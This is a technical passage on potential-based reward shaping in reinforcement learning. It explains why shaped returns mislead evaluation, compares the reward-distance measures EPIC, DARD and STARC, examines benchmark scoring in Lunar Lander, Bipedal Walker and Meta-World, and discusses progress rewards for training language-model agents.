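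Shaping preserves the differences between discounted returns but not their ratios, so percentages of the best possible return are misleading. The agent that never leaves the start has a discounted shaped return of 0.951, which is 50% of the best possible 1.914. Raising the potential by 1 lowers that agent's 50% to 0%. Reversing the sign of the original potential makes the best agent's return −0.086, so a percentage of the maximum is meaningless.

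Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. Bahrpeyma notes that adding a constant to the potential doesn't affect which actions the agent chooses, but does change any quantity that a program compares with a fixed number. A program might stop training, or move the agent to a harder level, once the average return passes 0.9. With the corridor's usual potential, an agent that has learned nothing would pass that test. It would also set off the automatic warning for reward farming described earlier, although no agent can farm a potential-based reward.

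Bahrpeyma adds that the shift isn't uniform in tasks that end, because the potential at the end must stay at zero. Raising the other potentials by c lowers the discounted return of an episode that reaches the goal by exactly c, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that an episode cut off after T steps loses only c(1 − γ^T). In the corridor with c = 1, those losses are 1 and 0.951, a small difference. With a limit of 20 steps, the second loss would be 0.182, and the gap in return between success and failure would depend heavily on c.

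### Value estimates and saved agents

Designers often look at an agent's value estimates as well as its returns, to see which states have high estimated values. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every value, so the estimates need correcting. With the usual potential, a fully trained corridor agent estimates 1.914 at the start and 1.1 one step from the goal. A map coloured by these values would make the states farthest from the goal look best. Adding Φ(s) back gives the task values, 0.914 and 1.

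The same correction applies when designers read a value as a probability. In an undiscounted task that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, a state's value is the chance of succeeding from there. With shaping, the value is that chance minus the state's potential, so it can be above 1 or below 0.

The most serious mistake is keeping the wrong agent. Training programs often save copies of the agent at intervals, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest average return. In the corridor, a program that uses the logged return will choose the agent that never moves over the one that walks straight to the goal, and may discard the better agent. In the failed grid-world runs, any checkpoint that always timed out would have scored higher than one that always reached the goal.

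Choosing checkpoints by discounted shaped return would be much safer if all of them face the same starting states and use the same potential. In the corridor, the potential left over at the time limit would then barely affect a comparison. Measuring task performance directly avoids the issue, and the grid-world study did this in its tests.

Returns that include shaping can't be compared directly between agents that trained with different potentials. The straight walk has a discounted return of 1.914 with the usual potential, 0.914 with the raised one and −0.086 with the reversed one. Someone who saw only these returns couldn't tell that they describe the same behaviour in the same task without comparing the reward functions.

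### Recognising the same task in two reward functions

Researchers who train programs to infer rewards from human data face this problem whenever they check whether a learned reward matches the intended one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is zero if two reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

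EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a standard form. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random, and let M be the average of m(s) over random states. The standard form is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, every reward for leaving s falls by 1. The average m(s) falls by the same amount, and because the formula subtracts m(s), the two changes cancel. Changes to the rewards for entering s cancel in the same way through γm(s′), and the last term removes any shift that is equal across all rewards.

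The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions (a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows). The EPIC distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for rewards that match perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and at every step an agent can stay where it is or move to the other room. The task gives 1 for each move from A to B, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go back and forth forever, for a discounted return of 5.26 from A. A designer then gives A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10. The table shows the correct shaping and the version that leaves out γ. Its last two columns give the standard form of each reward.

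| Move | Task reward | With potential-based shaping | With plain difference | Standard form of the first two | Standard form of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.775 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.275 | 0.775 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0.225 | −0.275 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.225 | 0.275 |

Under the task reward, m(A) is 0.5, m(B) is 0 and M is 0.25, so the standard form for the move from A to B is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275. Under the correctly shaped reward, m(A) is 5, m(B) is −5.5 and M is −0.25, so the standard form is 10 − 4.95 − 5 + 0.225, which is also 0.275.

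Comparing the raw rewards does not show which version is safe, because each shaped reward has a correlation of 0.84 with the task reward. After the first step of EPIC, the correct version is identical to the task reward, so the distance is 0. The plain difference has a correlation of 0.52 and a distance of 0.49. The plain difference also changes the best policy, because going to B and staying there is now worth 11, while going back and forth is worth 10.5.

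Gleave and colleagues also tested a more obvious method, which correlates the returns that two reward functions give to the same episodes. The offset −Φ(s_0) distorts this correlation when episodes start in different states. In the corridor with random starts, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets its highest task return when it starts near the goal, but its highest shaped return when it starts far away. The correlation is almost −1, so the method would treat the two rewards as opposites. In a test where a simulated point moved along a line towards a target, the method gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, while EPIC gave them a distance of less than 0.001.

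Training an agent on each reward and comparing the results can also make different rewards look equivalent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* describes two rewards for a small grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds, but an EPIC distance of 0.27. One of them includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. If the agent sometimes slips, it should accept a penalty of 1 to walk further from that cliff, so the two rewards then have different best policies.

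### Where EPIC goes wrong

The distance depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this, for a task in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. The reward was correct almost everywhere but was higher at a remote "mirage" than at the goal. Random movement rarely reached the mirage, so in a sample of random movement the mirage reward's distance from the true reward was 0.017. A reward learned from labelled examples looked worse, at 0.036. But agents trained on the learned reward had an average true return of −5.5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the mirage reward averaged −30.4. When the sample mixed random movement with expert routes, the mirage reward's distance rose to 0.397.

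They also proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is

16K‖R‖ × (distance)/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K, which is at least 1, measures how well the sample covers the states that good policies visit. This is reassuring in principle but very loose. Even with K = 1, a reward of typical size 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.001 allows a loss of 1.6.

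Episodes that end create a further problem, because the theory behind EPIC assumes that the process never stops. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the EPIC distance, which is right for an endless task. But in the corridor described earlier, a bonus of 0.02 for every step makes avoiding the goal worth more than reaching it. If the comparison covers only the steps before the episode ends, the EPIC distance between this harmful reward and the original is zero. The calculation has to include the ended state, with its reward of zero from then on.

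Another weakness of the standard form is that its averages pair each state with random next states, including ones the agent could never reach in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward was not trained on such transitions and may give them erratic values. Its alternative, DARD, draws next states according to the environment's transition rules.

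### What STARC changes

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the result that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that leave the average reward for each action in each state the same. The bonus and penalty for the gust of wind described earlier are a change of the third kind. EPIC treats the rewards with and without them as different, although no policy can gain from them.

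STARC is a family of distances that ignore all three kinds of change. One member uses the standard form

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)]

where V^π is the value function of any fixed policy π, such as moving at random. This is the average prediction error of an actor-critic agent whose critic has learned V^π perfectly, and shaping drops out of it for the reason given earlier. STARC then scales each standard form to the same size and measures how far apart they are. In the two-room example with random movement as π, the standard forms come out the same as EPIC's, because every move is possible and none depends on chance. If a locked door prevented the agent from going from B to A, the reward for that move would still affect EPIC but not STARC.

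Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance limits the possible loss from both sides. Take two policies that the second reward ranks in the wrong order. The true return at stake is at most

U × (best return − worst return) × (distance)

for some constant U, and a matching lower limit guarantees that a large distance means some pair of policies really does lose a lot. EPIC has no such lower limit. Its upper limit also uses the size of the rewards, which can be huge even if all policies get nearly the same return. In that case, the limit says very little about how much of the available return an agent might lose.

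In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. Changing how STARC measured size raised its correlation to 0.873.

The advantage disappears if the environment changes. Suppose the wind starts to blow left 90% of the time. With a bonus of 1 for going left and a penalty of 1 for going right, the agent now gains an average of 0.8 per gust, so training on that reward will teach it to look for windy places. EPIC's distinction between the two rewards is therefore correct if the designer intends to use them in other environments, and Gleave and colleagues chose to count impossible moves because rewards may be used this way. STARC suits a designer who knows which environment the agent will face.

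In larger environments, STARC distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far too high. For a simulated arm reaching for a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the usual reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. The estimates for a random reward and the negative of the usual reward were 1.38 and 1.71, which is the correct order. But someone who saw only the 0.90 would probably conclude that the two rewards described different tasks, so it helps to include a pair known to be equivalent.

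### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the potential

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an observer who can't see the reward function can't work out the potential by watching the agent, however long they watch.

An agent that always takes the best action gives away very little about its reward. A corridor agent that walks straight to the goal might be getting 1 there, or 5, or 1 plus the harmless one-way bonus of 0.02 per step. An agent that makes mistakes is more informative if bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. One standard model, called Boltzmann-rational, picks each action with a probability proportional to

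exp(β(Q*(s, a) − V*(s)))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes.

With β = 100, the agent at the start of the corridor steps forward 71% of the time, because bumping into the wall is worse by 0.0091. With the one-way bonus, bumping is worse by 0.0110 and the agent steps forward 75% of the time, so an observer who saw enough choices could detect the bonus. With potential-based shaping, both Q-values and V* rise by 1, so the agent still steps forward 71% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that the choices of such an agent determine its reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that average out over the next states. The same holds for agents that maximise return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

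An observer learns more from seeing the discounted shaped return of every complete episode as a number. These returns determine the potential at each starting state, but not at the states in between, because the intermediate potentials cancel. In the corridor, a return of 1.914 for the straight walk fits both a potential that rises steadily from −1 to 0 and one that stays at −1 until the last step.

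An observer can learn slightly less from comparisons between complete episodes than from the returns themselves. Suppose a judge picks the better of two episodes and makes more mistakes when their returns are close. From many such choices, the observer can work out how the potentials of the starting states differ, but not whether a constant has been added to all of them.

Short clips are different, because the potentials at their ends still affect the comparison. Under the task reward, one step forward from the start and one bump into the wall are both worth 0, so a judge should pick each half the time. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 0.109 and 0.01, and a judge with β = 10 would pick the step forward 73% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, including very short clips, an observer can recover the reward of every possible transition,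 shaping included. The proof requires the judge's mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the observer would learn only which clip was better, not by how much.

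## Measuring agents trained on shaped rewards

A designer can avoid the misleading returns described above by pausing training at intervals and testing the agent in separate episodes without shaping, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar did. But no single number from these tests is a complete measure of the agent's performance, and several popular benchmarks include progress rewards in their official scores.

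### Task return and success rate

The task return puts agents trained with different potentials, or with none, on the same scale. It should be discounted if speed matters, because every walk that reaches the corridor's goal has an undiscounted task return of 1. Its weakness is that the task reward may itself combine several things.

In the MiniGrid tasks, the reward for reaching the goal falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the time limit, so an agent's average reward combines its success rate and its speed. With a limit of 324 steps, an agent that always succeeds but takes 108 steps averages 0.70, and so does an agent that takes 20 steps but succeeds only 74% of the time. The reward also depends on the time limit, since the same 20-step path to the goal scores 0.94 with a limit of 324 and 0.82 with a limit of 100.

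The success rate distinguishes those two agents, but it doesn't measure speed and it treats all failures alike. On the lava grid, agents with the one-way bonus died in only 7.7% of early training episodes, the lowest rate of any group, because they were going in circles. Their success rate was zero, the same as if they had all died in the lava. A designer therefore also needs to know how the failed episodes ended.

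The test episodes should use maps or starting states that the designer has set aside, since an agent may have memorised the ones it trained on. There should also be many test episodes. If an agent's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of the measured rate is 9 percentage points with 20 episodes and 4 points with 100.

The way the agent picks its actions during the test can matter even more. A PPO agent assigns a probability to each action, so a tester can either sample actions from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In five runs on the lava grid with the goal reward alone, agents succeeded 76% of the time when their actions were sampled and 62% of the time when they always took the most likely action. Every failure in the second test was a loop. These agents have no memory, so one that always takes the most likely action does the same thing whenever it sees the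 same view, while sampling can break the loop.

### Path efficiency

Navigation researchers often combine success with the length of the route in a measure called SPL (success weighted by path length):

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i × ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

N is the number of test episodes. S_i is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest route, and p_i is the distance the agent travelled.

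Suppose an agent attempts the corridor four times. It walks 10 cells to the goal, then 12, then 20, and on the last attempt it never arrives. The four episodes score 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is 0.58, while the success rate is 75%.

SPL measures distance and ignores time, so an agent that waits at the start of the corridor for 100 steps before walking straight to the goal has a perfect SPL of 1, although its discounted task return is only 0.334. An SPL of 0.5 can mean that the agent always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary, or that it takes the shortest route in half of its attempts and fails in the rest, so it is best to report the success rate alongside SPL. The mix of long and short routes in the test also affects the score, because a detour of two cells lowers SPL by 0.17 on a 10-cell route but by only 0.02 on a 100-cell route.

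Researchers who use Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, train agents on one reward and evaluate them with separate metrics. In Habitat's point-navigation task, an agent has to reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building and then stop. The usual training reward is the reduction in walkable distance to the goal, plus a bonus for success and minus a small penalty for each step. To evaluate the agent, researchers report its success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length).

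Suppose one episode starts 10 metres from the goal and another starts 2 metres away. A perfect agent collects 10 points of progress reward in the first and 2 in the second, but its SPL is 1 in both. An agent that stops a metre short of the goal in the longer episode has a success and SPL of zero, but it still collects 9 points of progress reward, more than four times what the perfect agent gets in the shorter episode.

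### Speed of learning

Shaping is supposed to speed up learning, so researchers also need to measure agents throughout training. One measure is the number of training steps an agent takes to first reach a given success rate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar recorded this number for success rates of 50% and 80%.

Some agents never reach the threshold. Leaving them out of the average would make a method that works quickly in seven runs and fails in three look better than it is. An agent can also cross the threshold by luck. If its true success rate is 70%, it has a 24% chance of succeeding in at least 16 of 20 test episodes. Over ten such tests at the same level of skill, it has a 93% chance of scoring at least 80% once or more. Requiring several good tests in a row makes a lucky crossing less likely.

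The area under the success curve doesn't require a threshold. If the tests are evenly spaced, it is the average success rate over training, so runs that never learn count as zero. It can differ considerably from the final success rate, as these averages over ten runs show.

| Task and view | Reward | Area under the curve | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.76 |
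| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | Task reward only | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 0.93 |

In the last two rows, the potential clearly slowed learning but made little difference to the result.

The area under the learning curve depends on how long training lasts. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time from the start and never improves, while another fails completely for the first 200,000 steps and then always succeeds. The first agent has the larger area after 500,000 steps (0.8 against 0.6), the two are tied at 0.8 after a million, and the second is ahead after 2 million (0.9 against 0.8). A designer can't choose between the agents from the area alone, so evaluations should also report the final success rate.

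### What "solved" means in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks, includes a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, an episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. Most of those points can come from progress rewards.

The code of an earlier version, *lunar_lander.py*, calculates a potential at every step:

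Φ = −100 × (distance from the pad) − 100 × (speed) − 100 × (tilt) + 10 × (legs on the ground)

The reward is the plain difference in this potential, minus 0.3 for each step the main engine fires at full power and 0.03 for each step a side engine fires. On the last step, the program replaces the reward with −100 if the lander crashes or leaves the screen, or +100 if it comes to rest.

The lander starts about 1.41 units above the pad, with a random push. If the push gives it a speed of 0.5, its potential is −191. At rest in the middle of the pad with both legs down, its potential is 20, so the agent gains 211 points from the change in potential. It also gets 100 points for coming to rest and loses about 30 for fuel, based on a code comment about a simple hand-written controller, for a total of about 281.

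A harder push raises the score because the agent earns points for losing speed. With no push, the same landing and fuel use would score 231. The progress part of the score therefore depends on the starting state, as shaped returns generally do. It doesn't grow with the length of the episode, because the intermediate terms cancel when plain differences are summed without discounting.

An agent that crashes cannot score 200. Even with the hardest push, which gives a speed of about 1, it can earn at most 261 points for progress, and it loses 100 for crashing. But an agent can reach 200, and so solve the task, without landing on the pad. The pad extends 0.2 units to either side of its centre, and the agent gets the +100 wherever it comes to rest. If it settles 0.4 units from the centre, on level ground at the same height, it loses 40 points and still scores 241.

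An average score of 200 doesn't show that an agent lands reliably. A lander that crashes into the pad at a speed of 1 scores about −9, so an agent could crash this way in a quarter of its episodes, score 281 in the rest, and still average 208. The share of episodes that end at rest on the pad would be a better measure. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant for research on multiple objectives, makes it easier to see what earned the points. It returns four separate numbers: the landing result, the shaping reward, and a fuel penalty for each of the two kinds of engine.

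The threshold in the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* is much stricter. The agent has to walk a two-legged robot across uneven ground, and it earns a little over 300 points for forward progress if the robot reaches the far end. It loses 100 points if the robot falls and a small amount for using the motors. It needs 300 points within 1,600 steps to solve the task.

The robot's task is to make progress, so it makes sense for the score to include it. But 300 is so close to the maximum that the robot must also use its motors sparingly to reach it. A robot that reaches the end every time with a score of 290 does not count as having solved the task. *BipedalWalker v2*, the description of an older version, requires an average of 300 over 100 consecutive attempts. If full crossings score 310 and a fall halfway scores 45, the robot can fall in at most 3 of the 100 attempts.

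The two thresholds therefore measure different things, although both are labelled "solved". The football study described earlier avoided this problem by reporting goal differences without the checkpoint rewards.

### Meta-World and its two reward functions

Even when a score leaves out progress rewards, it can mislead if the agents being compared were trained on different progress rewards. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or putting an object in place. Its official score is the average success rate, but agents train on detailed progress rewards. Its developers replaced those rewards after the benchmark's release.

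*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions of Meta-World's rewards. In the original version, V1, the reward per step for picking up and placing an object ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200. In the replacement, V2, it ranges from 0 to 10, and returns are more similar across tasks. Many papers did not state which version they used, and some copied results from earlier papers that had used the other one.

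McLean and colleagues retrained several methods on both versions, with ten runs each. The table shows success rates in percent for three methods that learn many tasks at once and differ in how they share a neural network between tasks. The published figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Tasks and source of the figure | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
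| 10 tasks, retrained on V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| 10 tasks, retrained on V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 tasks, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| 50 tasks, retrained on V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| 50 tasks, retrained on V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published figures for ten tasks, MOORE leads SM by 17 points, but SM's figure matches its V1 result, while MOORE's comes from V2. SM leads by 2 points when both train on V2 and by 10 when both train on V1. On 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead is 12 points, but the two differ by less than one point when both train on the same version.

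The reward version doesn't explain all the differences between reported scores. McLean and colleagues got 83.2% for MOORE with V2, 5.5 points below the published 88.7%. If the published figure is right, MOORE still beats SM on ten tasks, but by 4 points instead of 17.

V2 probably helped because the agents' Q-values were easier to learn when rewards were a similar size in every task. Among methods that learn to adapt to new tasks, RL² did much worse with V1, while the choice of version made no clear difference to MAML. RL² takes the raw reward as an input, so a reward of 1,200 can disrupt its learning directly.

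Some researchers had noticed the change years earlier. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains in an appendix that its baseline results differ from those in the original Meta-World paper because the developers had rewritten many of the rewards. The new release of Meta-World offers both versions of the rewards, so researchers can state which one they used. McLean and colleagues urge researchers to run the methods they compare against themselves instead of copying old results.

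### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even when all agents train on the same reward, comparing them can be unfair if a designer adjusted that reward to suit one of them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this overfitting a reward function. They studied it on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent must spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

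They tested 5,196 such functions with Q-learning and ranked them by how well the agents did at the actual task. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse, so only about 54% of pairs of reward functions kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

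One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. When 107 reward functions written by people were ranked separately under four algorithms, no two rankings had a correlation above 0.25. Each ranking used averages over ten runs, so random variation must also have lowered the correlations, but Booth and colleagues confirmed several of the largest differences with many more runs.

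Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train the best agent they could in an hour. All the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted. The researchers counted participants as overfitting if they had tried and rejected a function that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, since a participant who cared about only one algorithm had no reason to keep a function that suited another.

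53% of the participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts, usually because they rated how good each state was without considering how the ratings would add up. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it best to stay at the water and drink forever. A potential would have prevented this mistake, but not necessarily overfitting, because a potential can also speed up one algorithm more than another.

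Overfitting is a particular problem for ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. If they designed the reward with that part in place, removing it may hurt performance only because the reward no longer suits the method. Comparisons between a new method and an older one have the same problem.

### A fair test of shaping

Bahrpeyma proposes nine things that a study of changing potentials should report and, for each, names the conclusion that readers can't draw without it. Most of the nine apply equally to fixed potentials.

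| The study should report | Without it, readers can't conclude that |
|---|---|
| Results without shaping | Shaping caused the improvement |
| Results with the best fixed potential | The potential needs to change during training |
| Results with the changes switched off | The changes helped, and not just the information in the potential |
| Similar tuning for every method | One method is better, and not merely better tuned |
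| Results with a deliberately wrong signal | The method can cope with bad guidance |
| How the program handles details such as episode endings | The theorem applies to the code |
| Task performance throughout training | A rising training reward means better performance |
| The number of runs and their spread | The difference is larger than chance |
| Whether the task was sparse to begin with | The result carries over to naturally sparse tasks |

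The last row covers studies that make a task sparse by removing its progress rewards. These tasks may still have a smooth structure that suits a potential function, which naturally sparse tasks may lack.

Equal tuning matters because the best score among several settings is partly due to luck. If six weights for a shaping reward are equally good, the best of their six mean scores will, on average, be about 1.3 standard errors above the true value. A baseline with only one setting doesn't get this advantage. Researchers can correct for this by trying the same number of settings for the baseline, then testing the chosen settings again with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Jeon and colleagues tested each shaping reward over a wide range of weights, so their results reflect the effort of tuning.

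The number of runs matters most when a method sometimes fails completely. Three of the ten shortest-path agents on the small-view wall task never learned. If the true failure rate is 30%, three runs have a 34% chance of including no failures, compared with 3% for ten runs. Reporting only the average would also hide this pattern. The ten agents had an average area under the curve of 0.65, but three were at zero and the other seven averaged 0.93.

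Training agents with a deliberately wrong potential shows how much a bad guess would harm learning, which Müller and Kudenko tested with wrong labels. It can also expose errors in the program. With correct potential-based shaping, reversing the sign of the potential may slow learning but can't change the best policy. If agents on a task as small as the corridor settle on a worse policy even after long training with thorough exploration, the program probably handles the discount or the ends of episodes incorrectly.

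Researchers should also say what information the potential uses. The shortest-path potential on the lava grid relies on a map that the agent never sees, which may explain part of its advantage. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest giving the shortest-path distance directly to the critic as a further control. If agents without shaping then learned as fast as those with it, the benefit would come from the map and not from supplying it through the reward.

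Many papers leave out basic facts about the learning problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars, and only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and time step length. A reader needs the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode to check whether a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

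### Reasons to log the shaped return anyway

The shaped return is a poor measure of success, but it helps explain why training goes wrong because the agent trains on it. Bahrpeyma recommends evaluating agents by the task reward and reporting the shaped return separately. Logging the two rewards separately also makes it possible to compare their sizes, whose ratio can change if the program normalises their sum.

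Logged rewards can be used to test the code for potential-based shaping. In an episode that reaches the goal, the discounted shaping rewards must add up to −Φ(s_0), whatever route the agent took. In the corridor with the potential that rises from 0 to 0.9, the sum should be zero. If the program mistakenly gives the goal a potential of 1 instead of 0, the sum is 0.904 for the straight walk and 0.886 for the 12-step walk. In an episode that stops at the time limit, the sum should be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) if the program keeps the potential of the final state. The test requires the rewards from before normalisation.

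Splitting the log by how episodes ended is also informative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this and found that episodes that timed out collected more total reward than successful ones, which a single average for each run would not have shown.

The shaped return is less helpful for detecting progress before the agent first reaches the goal. In the corridor, an agent that waits at the start until the time limit has a discounted shaped return of 0.951, and one that walks to the last cell before the goal and waits there has 0.995. The closest distance to the goal in each episode separates them much more clearly, at 10 cells for the first agent and 1 for the second, and it doesn't depend on the potential or the discount.

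## Progress rewards for language-model agents

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve maths problems, prove theorems and do tasks on websites. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer or a finished task and 0 otherwise, so it is as sparse as the reward in the corridor. *VeriGate* (2026) calls this an outcome reward and distinguishes it from a process reward, which scores each step. Outcome rewards are hard to exploit if the final check is reliable. Process rewards provide more information, but they often come from another trained model, which can be wrong.

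The agent here is the language model, and the state is all the text it has: the prompt, what it has written so far, and any results from tools or web pages. An action can be a single token (a word or part of a word), a line of reasoning, a proof command or a click. An episode is one solution, one proof or one attempt at a web task.

The natural potential is the chance of success from the current text. A trainer can estimate it by having the model finish the same partial solution several times. If three of four continuations reach the right answer, the potential is about 0.75. The usual conditions for policy invariance still apply, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) confirms for potentials that depend on the whole history. The requirement that the potential be zero at the end is easy to miss here, because a finished correct answer has a success chance of 1. The outcome reward already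 includes that 1, so the potential has to drop to 0.

### Why shaping cancels in a group average

A widely used training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If R_g is the total reward of answer g, every token in that answer gets the credit

A_g = (R_g − R̄)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

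where R̄ is the group's average reward. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

Now add potential-based shaping without discounting. If the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards of any answer to prompt x add up to −Φ(x), as in any other episode. The group's average falls by the same amount, so

(R_g − Φ(x)) − (R̄ − Φ(x)) = R_g − R̄

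The standard deviation doesn't change either. Suppose one of four answers is correct and Φ(x) is 0.4. The correct answer's total falls from 1 to 0.6 and the average from 0.25 to −0.15, so the correct answer is still 0.75 above the average. Shaping has no effect on training here, even if the potential is perfect.

If the program keeps the final potential, only the prompt's potential cancels, and each answer's total includes a score for how it ended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score the quality of a whole chain of reasoning and used the scores as rewards, with gains of up to 3.9%. Such a score differs between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel when they are compared. It may well be useful, but it changes the objective the model is trained on.

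A mismatched discount can also change which answers GRPO favours. Suppose the shaping uses γ = 0.999 per token, the program adds up the rewards without discounting, and the potential stays at 0.5 until the end. The shaping rewards then total about −Φ(x) − 0.5 for an answer of 1,000 tokens, but about −Φ(x) − 0.1 for an answer of 200 tokens. GRPO would favour the shorter answer even if both were correct.

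### Credit for single steps

Shaping can affect training if the trainer credits each step separately, for example with the total reward from that step to the end. The shaping rewards from state s_t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), so the step gets R − Φ(s_t). Φ(s_t) is then the noise-reducing baseline that Canonaco and colleagues described.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Its first step raises this to 80%, its second contains a mistake that lowers it to 20%, and its third gives a wrong answer. The table shows three ways to assign credit, before any division by the standard deviation.

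| Step | Chance of success before and after | Outcome minus group average | Return from this step, with shaping | The step's own shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 → 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 → wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The good first step still has a shaped return of −0.5 because this solution failed. But 80% of the solutions that begin with this step succeed, so its average credit is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The reward in the last column gives the step this 0.3 immediately.

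The two kinds of credit agree on average only when the potential is the model's own chance of success. With any other potential, crediting a step with only its own shaping reward counts the gain but leaves out the later shaping rewards that would offset it, so the cancellation behind policy invariance no longer applies.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, made this kind of credit the basis of a training method. Automatically produced process rewards had until then improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. Setlur and colleagues pointed out that rewarding changes in the model's own chance of success gives the same policy update as the outcome reward alone. They therefore measured progress by the success rate of a different model, which they called the prover. A step's credit is

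Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where Q^π is the trained model's chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight.

The prover should not be too strong. Suppose a step raises the trained model's chance of solving a problem from 0.2 to 0.4. If a prover makes four attempts with that model and keeps a correct one if it finds any, its chance rises from 0.59 to 0.87, a larger gain than the model's. A prover with 32 attempts succeeds over 99.9% of the time both before and after the step, so its chance barely changes.

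Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on maths problems. With progress rewards, accuracy on test problems was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model reached the outcome-only level in about a sixth of the training iterations. The smaller model was also the better prover for training both models. Both comparisons are based on correct answers rather than training reward. The iteration count excludes the solutions sampled beforehand to train a network that predicts the prover's progress.

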